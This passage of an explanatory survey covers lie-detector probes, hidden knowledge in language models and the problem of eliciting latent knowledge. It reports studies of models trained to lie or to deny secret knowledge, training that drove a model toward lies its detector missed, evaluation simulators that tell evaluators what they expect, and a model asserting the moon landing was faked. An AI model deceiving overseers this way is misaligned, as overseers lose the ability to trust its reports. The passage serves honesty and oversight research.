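A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would satisfy this equation, so their method also penalises outputs near 0.5. Training the probe without labels has the advantage that labellers' mistakes can't affect it. But other properties besides truth can belong to exactly one sentence in each pair. If most people would agree with exactly one sentence in each pair, for example, a probe for popular opinion satisfies the equation perfectly. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) cites a similar objection by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, that the method may find the most salient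 feature instead of knowledge.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that a simple probe was enough to separate true statements from false ones. They averaged the model's activations for true statements and for false ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the truth direction. Pushing activations along this direction also changed the model's output, which suggested that the model used the direction.

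Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes trained on plain statements did badly on negated ones, and Poulis and colleagues show where in the network this happens. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so it was getting nearly every pair backwards rather than guessing. This would happen if the early layers represented only whether the city and the country belong together. The probe would then classify "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Australia" as false.

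The problem went away in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction unaffected by negation accounted for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the direction unaffected by negation accounted for the larger share.

Bao and colleagues think the failure depends more on the model than on the probe. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalised on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold. They also took Llama-3.1-8B's activations from about layer 12, where the two directions were still equally strong, so probes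 at a deeper layer might have done better.

### Does one probe work for every kind of question?

Bao and colleagues' probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on quiz questions. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a probe on each of seven sets of questions, ranging from trivia to biology and arithmetic, and compared the probes' weights. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. When the researchers forced each probe to use as few activations as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of them. A probe trained on six of the tasks did much worse on the seventh than one trained on that task.

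Bao and colleagues mostly tested whether a given statement was true, while Azizian and colleagues tested whether the model's own answer was right. A model about to make an arithmetic mistake may be in a very different state from one asked about a protein it has never heard of, even though both give wrong answers.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes carried over well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, where the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all of these did well on all of them, so a shared direction existed even though the narrower probes had not captured it.

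However, pushing the model's activations along the general direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while pushing them along the specialised directions increased it. Information can be present in the activations without the model using it, and such use was one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief.

Probe scores also depend on how statements are worded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote statements with typos, in French and Spanish, and in the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured each version's unfamiliarity by how improbable its tokens were under the model. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. In all ten models they tested, scores fell as the text became less familiar. Because they trained a new probe on each altered version, they attribute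 the decline to the model's representations rather than the probe. The decline also appeared on questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording, and larger Llama models were, if anything, less robust.

Some of this decline may have little to do with knowledge, since a person who knows that Paris is in France might fail to recognise the claim in a garbled sentence. Asking the model directly whether a statement was true also worked less well as the text became stranger, and on the simple statements it got worse faster than the probes did. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that a milder change, in the register of medical questions, left the truth direction largely intact, although negation and a change of source material still broke it.

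Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of the question instead. They used nine kinds of statement, including these:

| Task | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Recall it |
| Counting | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Recall five facts and keep count |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | Calculate |
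| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | Calculate and keep intermediate results |

Probes for single facts were almost perfect from the early or middle layers on. For arithmetic, a usable truth direction appeared only in later layers, and the activations for right and wrong sums increasingly overlapped when there was more than one operation. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where the model can just compare the two, scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on lists of that length, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed.

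Instructions also changed the results. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost unrelated to the one found without the question. But the question made probes carry over better between some tasks. With it, a probe trained only on one-operation sums separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly.

One explanation is that the model doesn't work out whether a sum is right until the task requires it. If so, a probe has nothing to detect when the model is only reading a difficult claim, even if the model could give the right answer after writing out some reasoning. The four models in this study had at most 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

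### Statements the model has no view on

A true-or-false probe scores any statement, even one about something the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore built a probe with a third answer. They call a statement true for a model if what the model has learned supports the statement strongly enough, false if it supports the negation strongly enough, and *neither* if it does not support either strongly enough. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a statement would be *neither* if the statement and its negation each had support of 0.5.

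A score of 0.5 from an ordinary probe is harder to interpret, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may work poorly on that kind of statement.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used invented names to write statements that no model could know about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They mixed these with true and false statements about real cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false.

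Their own probe examines every token in the sentence, not only the last, and picks out the few that carry a signal. It combines three classifiers, one for each answer, and uses a separate set of labelled statements to determine when the evidence is strong enough to give a single answer. It was more accurate than the ordinary probes and carried over better to new subjects.

The directions for "true" and "false" also spanned almost two full dimensions, averaging 1.93 out of a possible 2 across models by one measure. Exact opposites would lie along a single line, so this result is evidence against treating "false" as simply the opposite of "true", as Burns and colleagues' method does.

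The evidence for the third category is weaker. "Staakess" is a strange word, so a classifier that only detected unfamiliar names would pass the test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation. A harder test would use a real but obscure town that appeared in one model's training text and not in another's. If further testing supported the category, testers could represent a speaker with no opinion, which the logic program of Icard and colleagues could not do.

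### Can a model know more than it says?

When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, it is tempting to say that the model knew the answer all along. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give this idea a definition that can be calculated. They take a question *q* with a set of correct answers *A* and a set of plausible incorrect answers *B*, and a function *S* that scores each answer using information from the model. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to *S*, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

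K(*q*; *S*) = (number of pairs with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*)) / (|*A*| × |*B*|)

Here *a* is a correct answer, *b* is an incorrect one, and |*A*| and |*B*| are the numbers of each. A score of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. When a question about a fact can be worded in several ways, the definition averages K over the wordings.

An external function may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal function may use the model's activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average K than every external function, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

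Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", with two correct and three incorrect answers. The scores here are invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Perth | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The two correct and three incorrect answers form six pairs. Output probability ranks "Canberra" above Melbourne and Perth but not Sydney, and ranks "The city of Canberra" above only Perth. Three of the six pairs are therefore ranked correctly, so K = 0.5. The probe scores both correct answers above all three incorrect ones, so K = 1. If this happened over many questions, and no other external function did better, the model would have hidden knowledge.

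Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if the model had never produced it, and had another language model grade them. They tried three external functions: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal function was a linear probe trained on other questions.

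In one case the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Output probability ranked three of the eight answer pairs correctly, asking the model to verify each answer got five right, and the probe got all eight right. In 1,000 attempts, the model never wrote "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset.

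The probe's average K was higher than that of the best external function for every model and every type of question. The relative gap, such as 40% for a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, even though the probe ranked the correct answers above every incorrect one.

The gain is smaller in practice, because the probe can't choose a correct answer that the model never writes. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

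Newer results make hidden knowledge look less common. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on three multiple-choice knowledge tests. It used 50 labelled questions to find a truth direction, then compared the direction's accuracy with that of the model's own choice of a lettered option. The model's choice was more accurate in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3.4 to 26 percentage points. When the paper instead scored each option by the probability the model gave its text, the direction was more accurate in 34 of the 36.

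The size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers read the output. A model that rarely writes the right answer unprompted may still pick it out of a list. Gekhman and colleagues included one such check, asking the model to verify answers, and it was the best of their three external functions. But their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external function. A better way of asking could shrink the gap, and no finite number of attempts can prove that no better way exists.

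Other comparisons are also mixed. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that using activations raised the AUROC of error detection by 0.0016 to 0.0596 over using the output alone. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on activations often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answer did, especially for less common statistics. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" to all 1,703 items in a test, while a probe separated the valid items from the invalid ones with a score of 0.964.

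Armstrong and colleagues found one clear exception on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The truth direction outperformed the output there in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. One would expect a gap, since the training text repeats those misconceptions. The advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models, and they suggest that the outputs of larger models improve enough to close the gap.

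### What has the probe detected?

A probe can be accurate without detecting truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a warning from Marks and Tegmark that probes which fail on new statements may have found "other features that correlate with truth on their training data". If a labeller uses an atlas to mark statements as true or false, at least three properties could explain the labels.

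| Statement | True? | Widely asserted? | Would the labeller call it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perth is the capital of Australia | No | No | No |
| A broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck | No | Yes | No |
| An obscure mistake in the labeller's atlas | No | No | Yes |

If the training statements are all like the two about Australia, truth, popularity and the labeller's opinion give the same labels. Fitting a probe for any one of them is then the same calculation and produces the same weights. However accurate the probe is on such statements, we can't tell which property it detects without testing it on cases like the last two, where the labels differ.

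*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how far this can mislead. In a simple game, the prompt tells a model whether a flag is 0 or 1, and the model has to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time, then fitted a truth probe on conversations with allies. The probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals.

In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could have learned either. Jayabahu then fitted a probe on both kinds of conversation, so that the two sometimes differed, and it scored a perfect 1.000. The true value was therefore in the activations, and the earlier result does not show that the model had learned to hide it. This case is easier than most, because the prompt states the value and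 the probe may just be reading a copy of it.

Ying and colleagues tried to separate truth from what the user expects. They told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user would expect false statements. A probe for truth should rank the true statements higher, while a probe for expected statements should rank the false ones higher. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55, so they weren't cleanly detecting either. Probes trained on real facts also worked on statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which describes an event that never happened. The probe may be detecting agreement with the standard texts on a subject, which for geography coincides with truth.

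Slocum and colleagues used invented documents to plant claims that a human labeller would have called false. A truth probe classified most of these claims as true, so it wasn't predicting the labeller's opinion. But it may have been tracking what is widely asserted, because the documents had also made the claims common in the model's recent training text. A persuasive prompt also led the probe to classify the claims as true for most subjects, so a probe can classify a claim as true even when the model would give it up under challenge.

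Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate false statements that people of a past era believed from false statements they rejected. This probe's direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction, so the truth probe was not simply detecting what a role-played character would endorse.

To separate truth from popularity, researchers could train a small model on text they wrote themselves. Most of the documents might give the wrong founding date for an imaginary town, while the town's official register gives the right one and other documents show that such registers are reliable. If a probe trained on ordinary facts classified the register's date as true, it would be detecting more than how often a claim appears. In the same experiment, the researchers could separate truth from the labeller's opinion by having someone label the probe's training statements using a list with known,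 systematic errors. They would then test the probe on new statements that the list gets wrong.

Many studies exclude the cases that would be most useful here, those in which the model believes something false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to lie, then discards every question on which that answer is wrong. This suits its purpose of catching a model contradicting something it knows. But belief and truth then have the same labels throughout, so we can't tell from the results which of them a probe detects.

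Even a successful experiment would cover only subjects on which the researchers know the answers. On a question nobody can check, they would have to assume that the probe still works the same way. Friedl and colleagues have proved a related limit on training a model through feedback on its behaviour.

### Labelling lies by what the model believes

A probe meant to catch lies needs labels based on what the model believes rather than what is true. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) therefore say that a conversation contains a *knowing falsehood* if the model's final reply asserts at least one statement *s* that the model believes to be false. They write this belief as Bel<sub>M</sub>(¬*s* | *C*), where M is the model, ¬*s* is the negation of *s*, and *C* is everything in the conversation before the reply, including the model's reasoning.

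Belief is the difficult part, and they count a model as believing a statement if any one of these conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the result of a search.
- The model affirms the statement when the testers remove whatever pressure or incentive would lead it to deny it, and change as little else as possible.
- The model does well on training text that it could predict only if it had absorbed the statement.

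The definition covers a true statement that the model believes is false, such as "Canberra" from a model that believes Australia's capital is Sydney. It leaves out statements that are true but misleading, and it doesn't mention intent to deceive.

Each condition has limits. Under the first, a model would count as lying if it said "Canberra" after a search returned a page saying that Sydney is Australia's capital, even though it may just have distrusted the page. The second relies on the model's own words, as MASK does, and assumes that the testers have found every incentive. The third is easiest to apply when researchers have planted the belief themselves, because otherwise they must know what was in the training text and what the model needed to learn from it.

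## Does rewarding true answers produce an honest model?

If developers could train a model to report its beliefs, they wouldn't have to search the model for them. The obvious way is to ask it questions, check its answers and reward the true ones. This becomes difficult when the model knows things that the people checking can't find out.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave this problem its name, often shortened to ELK. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show next, given its current view and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery. People judge which predicted videos look good, and a program searches for actions that lead to such videos. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake while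 the video still looks fine.

A model that correctly predicts a video of a fake diamond has presumably worked out that the diamond is fake. The developers therefore add a second output, called a reporter, which draws on the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases in which people can see what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all the training questions correctly:

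- A *direct translator* finds where the model's calculations place the diamond and puts this into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

When a convincing fake is on the pedestal, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Friedl and colleagues use the broader term *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator could also be a program or another model.

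### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what. In their example, an AI system, or "agent", uses a written report to answer questions about the weather.

| Node | What it stands for | What it directly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Whether the sun is shining | The measurements |
| M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub>, M<sub>3</sub> | Reported temperature, rainfall and wind speed | The answer and the reward |
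| Q | The question | The answer and the reward |
| D | The agent's answer | The reward |
| U | The reward during training | Nothing |

A variable is *observable* for an agent if the agent sees its value before answering, and *latent* if not. The sunshine is latent for the weather reporter, which can only infer it from the measurements. It is also latent for the developers, who see the same reports. They can't base a reward on something they haven't observed, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to U.

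A latent variable can become observable. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. In the diagram, the telescope would add an arrow from the planet to Galle's decision.

An agent is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward however the environment changes. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams and always reads zero, while the developers check answers against another station. Once a robustly capable agent learns of the fault, it stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from how windy it usually is.

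Friedl and colleagues then distinguish two versions of the diagram. M\* describes the environment as it really is, and M<sup>A</sup> describes it as the agent believes it to be. If *o* stands for everything the agent observes, the definitions for a question about Y are:

- The answer *y* is truthful if Y = *y*.
- The answer *y* is honest if P<sub>A</sub>(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ P<sub>A</sub>(Y = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible value *y*′, where P<sub>A</sub> is the probability according to M<sup>A</sup>.

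The honest answer is therefore the one the agent considers most probable. Suppose the report describes a warm, dry day, and the agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.7. "Sunny" is then the honest answer, even if the sky turns out to be overcast.

This definition ignores how sure the agent is. If the agent gives sun a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.35 and fog 0.25, "The sun is shining" counts as honest even though the agent thinks it is probably false. Friedl and colleagues chose to define honesty for plain assertions because language models usually make these, and they accept that a question about probabilities would need a different definition. But by the everyday standard of saying what one believes, this agent should say it isn't sure.

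### When honest answers are also true

An honest answer can be false because the speaker lacks information or because he is wrong about how the world works. The referee whose linesmen wrongly reported an offside lacked the information to make the right call. Friedl and colleagues contrast him with a referee who believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, when in fact they never make mistakes. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he overrules them. He has the information he needs but is wrong about whether he can trust it.

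Friedl and colleagues prove that when neither problem arises, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent's observations settle the question. According to M\*, the true value of Y then has probability 1 given what the agent observes.
2. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every change to its environment must have a nearly correct picture of that environment. If its expected reward never falls short of the best possible by more than δ, its probabilities are off by at most *C*δ, where *C* is a constant.
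3. The agent therefore gives the true value a probability of at least 1 − *C*δ, and any other value at most *C*δ.
4. If *C*δ is below ½, the true value is the one the agent considers most probable, so the honest answer is true.

For example, if each of the agent's probabilities is off by at most 0.3, the agent gives the truth a probability of at least 0.7 and every alternative at most 0.3.

Richens and Everitt's result covers almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the facts and giving the answer doesn't change them. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but telling customers that a bank is about to fail might cause it to fail.

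The first step is very demanding. Temperature, rainfall and wind speed would rarely be enough to determine whether the sun is shining, so the theorem barely applies to the weather reporter. But rewarding true answers would still encourage the reporter to be honest if the developers could check them infallibly. If a perfect video review checks every decision and a referee earns a point for each correct one, his best policy is to say whatever he thinks most likely, which is honest by definition even if he is often wrong. The difficulties come from evaluators who make mistakes.

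### An engineer labels 1,000 code samples

Friedl and colleagues also describe an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 samples and the agent earns a point whenever its verdict matches the label. An honest agent gives its own best judgement, while an evaluation simulator predicts the engineer's label. Assume both understand the code perfectly.

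| The engineer's labels | Honest agent's score | Simulator's score |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 wrong in a predictable way | 980 | 1,000 |
| 20 wrong at random | 980 | 980 |

If the engineer never thinks to check what a function does with an empty list, the predictable errors might all involve functions that fail only in that case. The simulator learns to pass these functions too. Random errors, such as slips of the mouse, don't help it because it can't predict which labels will be slips, so its best prediction is always the right label.

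Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes *learnable* if, for some question and some set of observations, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose 50 of the samples have the empty-list bug. The engineer misses it in 20 of them, and nothing indicates which 20. "Incorrect" is still the most likely label for a sample with this bug, so the mistakes aren't learnable, and the simulator and the honest agent give the same answers. If the engineer misses it in 30, the simulator does better by passing all 50, and scores 980 to the honest agent's 970.

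When the mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This follows almost directly from the reward, since an agent rewarded for agreeing with the engineer does best by agreeing even when the engineer is wrong, whether or not it wants to deceive anyone.

Real training rarely finds the best possible policy, so a few errors may do no harm. Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. They suggest several ways to reduce errors, such as penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better. AI critics could also point out how the person might be wrong, and developers could recheck the few labels that most favour the simulator.

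Perfect labels don't solve the problem either. Both agents score 1,000, so the scores are no reason to prefer either. Suppose that 100 later samples contain bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest agent rejects all 100, and the simulator passes them all. The same engineer, auditing the results, would give the simulator full marks and the honest agent none.

Friedl and colleagues prove this in general. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other circumstances, and training is indifferent between robustly capable agents, then training may produce the evaluation simulator. An agent that aims to say what is true and one that aims to match the evaluator behave the same way throughout training, so both get a perfect score and training could produce either.

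Economists have methods that make honesty the best strategy, but these depend on delivering the reward. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them, because the auctioneer will hand it over to the winner. A deployed model typically gets no reward for an honest answer, so it has to be honest without one.

### How much the theorem rules out

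The result that Friedl and colleagues call an impossibility theorem rules out only a guarantee that training will produce an honest agent. It doesn't show that training will produce a simulator, or how likely this is. Their definition of indifference also depends on what the developers know, so a training method that always produced honest agents would still count as indifferent if the developers couldn't tell that it did.

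Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. A model trained on sums of small numbers might have learned a rule that fails above a million, but few people would worry about this because it would be such an odd rule to learn. An evaluation simulator is a more serious possibility for language models, because pretraining already gives them much of the ability this requires by teaching them to predict what different people would write.

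The proof assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. This makes the result stronger in one way, since the problem remains even when they share every concept. But it leaves out the task of mapping between an AI system's model of the world and a person's, which ARC, the research centre that published the 2021 report, called the core difficulty.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The prediction model might record what is at each point in space. A translator could search those points for the diamond and report which of the person's three options applies. Translation would be much harder if the model predicted human affairs from abstract social principles that don't include any individual's beliefs. If a user asked such a model what the prime minister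 believes, it might have no matching variable, and the definition of honesty would not apply. A simulator could still answer, since it only has to predict what the evaluator would say. The LessWrong forum post *core assumptions of elk* argues that the problem can be solved only if "diamond" is a natural concept for both the person and the model.

The theorem also assumes unambiguous questions. ARC limited its request for solutions to "straightforward" questions, whose right answer is clear and known to the model. Even "Is this code correct?" may be ambiguous. If the specification doesn't mention empty lists, an engineer could reasonably mark a function correct even if it crashes on one. The 20 "mistakes" would then show what the engineer means by "correct", which the developers would want the model to learn. A model learns from labels both what a question means and which answers are true,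 and it isn't always obvious which it is learning from a surprising label.

### Can training favour honest models?

The theorem applies only to indifferent training. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for features of the human simulator that training could penalise, and for cases in which each penalty would fail.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | When it could fail |
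|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator must contain a model of human reasoning | The prediction model is so large that translating it is more complex than modelling a person |
| Computing time | A translator can reuse conclusions that the prediction model has already reached | Looking up those conclusions takes longer than imitating a person |
| Use of later stages of the calculation | A simulator needs to know what the video will show | A thief rigs the camera first, so it is clear what people will believe before it is clear whether he will take the diamond |
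| Inconsistent answers across cases | A simulator reports tampering only where people could detect it | The simulator learns to keep its answers consistent |

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses better labels. The person operating the vault could try to fool the others and then label what really happened, as an engineer could plant a bug in code and then label it. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. One that simulated a very careful observer, who considered every trick a person could think of, would get them right, but it would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

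Christiano and colleagues count a method as a failure if they can describe any plausible case in which it goes wrong, so a method they reject might still work on real models. ARC later invited proposals from the public, evaluated 30 from 25 people, and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of those people. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but Friedl and colleagues still offer no solution in 2026.

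Some evidence suggests that a model's own concepts can steer it towards the truth. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label claims as true or false without human help. Their program starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, and it penalises contradictions. They then trained the model on the result. Because nobody judges the answers, the model has no evaluator to simulate.

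Training on these labels worked as well as training on the true ones for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA and for school mathematics. In another test, the model picked which of two blog posts a man had written with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. A simulator of those annotators would have scored about 60%, so this is good evidence that a model can give better answers than its evaluators would. The method failed when the "right" answer was whichever of two poems mentioned the sun. This preference was arbitrary and had no clear connection to the quality of a poem, and the model did no better than chance.

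The method therefore depends on truth being the most prominent pattern in the data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when it isn't. They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a note that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another version, they added extra punctuation. Most methods sorted political statements by whether they leaned left or right, even when the prompt asked whether they were true.

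They also tried training sets in which nearly every example had the same label, and test sets that mixed mathematics with political value judgements. A good method should be less confident about the value judgements. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges. The methods included training on easy labelled examples in the hope that the model would do well on hard ones, which is the basic strategy Christiano and colleagues started from. Combining methods helped only partly.

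In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model how good its evaluator is. In one experiment, a small model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. When the user was wrong, the reward was 1 for disagreeing and *s* for agreeing. During training *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing with a mistake sometimes brought a higher reward than disagreeing.

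After training, the prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of 0%, which the model had never encountered. The model then wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. That figure is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked and three failed. In a second experiment, on political even-handedness, the method raised the score from 49.8% to 64.8% after training on biased articles, but the model had scored 82.0% before any of this training.

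Harris and colleagues could write accurate descriptions of the evaluator's faults because they had designed those faults. The engineer who never thinks of empty lists couldn't describe that fault in a prompt. A model might also learn to give whatever answer people would expect from a perfect evaluator, which is still a kind of simulation.

### Feedback from inside the model

The theorem concerns feedback on what an agent does, so it leaves open whether feedback from probes on its activations could help. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a probe as a lie detector while preparing training data. Each example paired a truthful reply with a deceptive one. If the detector flagged a reply, an expensive, reliable labeller judged it. Otherwise, a cheap labeller that preferred lies judged it.

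The researchers simulated both labellers by giving an undetected lie a score of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that the truth wins a comparison is:

P(truth wins) = e<sup>*t*</sup> / (e<sup>*t*</sup> + e<sup>*d*</sup>)

Here *t* is the truthful reply's score and *d* is the deceptive reply's score. An undetected lie therefore beats the truthful reply about 73% of the time, while a detected lie does so about 12% of the time.

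The researchers set the detector to catch 99% of lies. After training, 34% of replies from a model with 1 billion parameters were undetected lies, compared with 14% from a model with 405 billion. The improvement with size is encouraging, but 14% is high for a detector this sensitive, which suggests that training had steered the model towards lies the detector missed. When the detector was trained on a different kind of data, it also flagged too many truthful replies to be practical. They used it only for labelling because training a model directly against a detector can teach the model to evade it.

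In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to provide the reward. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, and scored another copy's attempts to retract or correct doubtful claims. The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, while 35 came from inserting its corrections into the text as it wrote and 13 from the corrections themselves.

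These methods use more than the model's behaviour, but the probes still have to be trained on labelled examples. Prasad and colleagues trained theirs to predict the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. If Gemini's mistakes follow a pattern, the probes may learn it too. Prasad and colleagues expect simple probes to be less prone to this kind of problem than a large reward model, because simple probes can learn fewer rules.

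Researchers can test such methods fairly if they plant the hidden knowledge themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secret was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which did not involve reading activations.

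### What happens under pressure

The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues measures a more familiar kind of dishonesty, in which a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of test, which include asking a model to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics or continue a draft that contains false claims.

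Recent results show that models often fail to be honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, now an old model, was honest in 53.6% of cases. Adjusting its activations as it wrote raised this to as much as 81.2%, with the largest gains on facts that the model knew or had in its prompt. Newer models also fail to be honest. Mythos 5.1, for example, wrote that the moon landing was faked.

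A high score on MASK doesn't show that a model will be honest elsewhere. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), 12 models played a game in which an impostor must deceive the other players. Their MASK scores did not significantly predict how often they won as the impostor. GPT-5 scored high on MASK and won about as often as the average model. With only 12 models, the comparison could easily have missed a real connection. Win rate is also a poor measure of dishonesty, because winning takes skill and lying is hardly dishonest when the rules of the game call for it.

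An evaluation simulator could get a perfect score on MASK, because its answer stays the same under pressure as long as its evaluator's opinion does. To detect it, a tester needs questions that the evaluator gets wrong and separate evidence that the model knows the right answers. For example, the tester could plant the empty-list bug in a function and ask the model whether the function is correct, then ask it in a separate conversation to write a program that uses the function. If the model says the function is correct but guards against empty lists in the program, it is probably repeating the engineer's opinion rather than giving its own.

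## Can a model avoid falsehoods by saying it does not know?

A model that always reports its beliefs still needs a way to respond when it has none. OpenAI argues that hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact, are not inevitable, because a model can say "I don't know". A model that gave this reply to every question would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. A useful model has to answer questions while keeping its errors rare, and researchers have proved several limits on how many it can answer this way.

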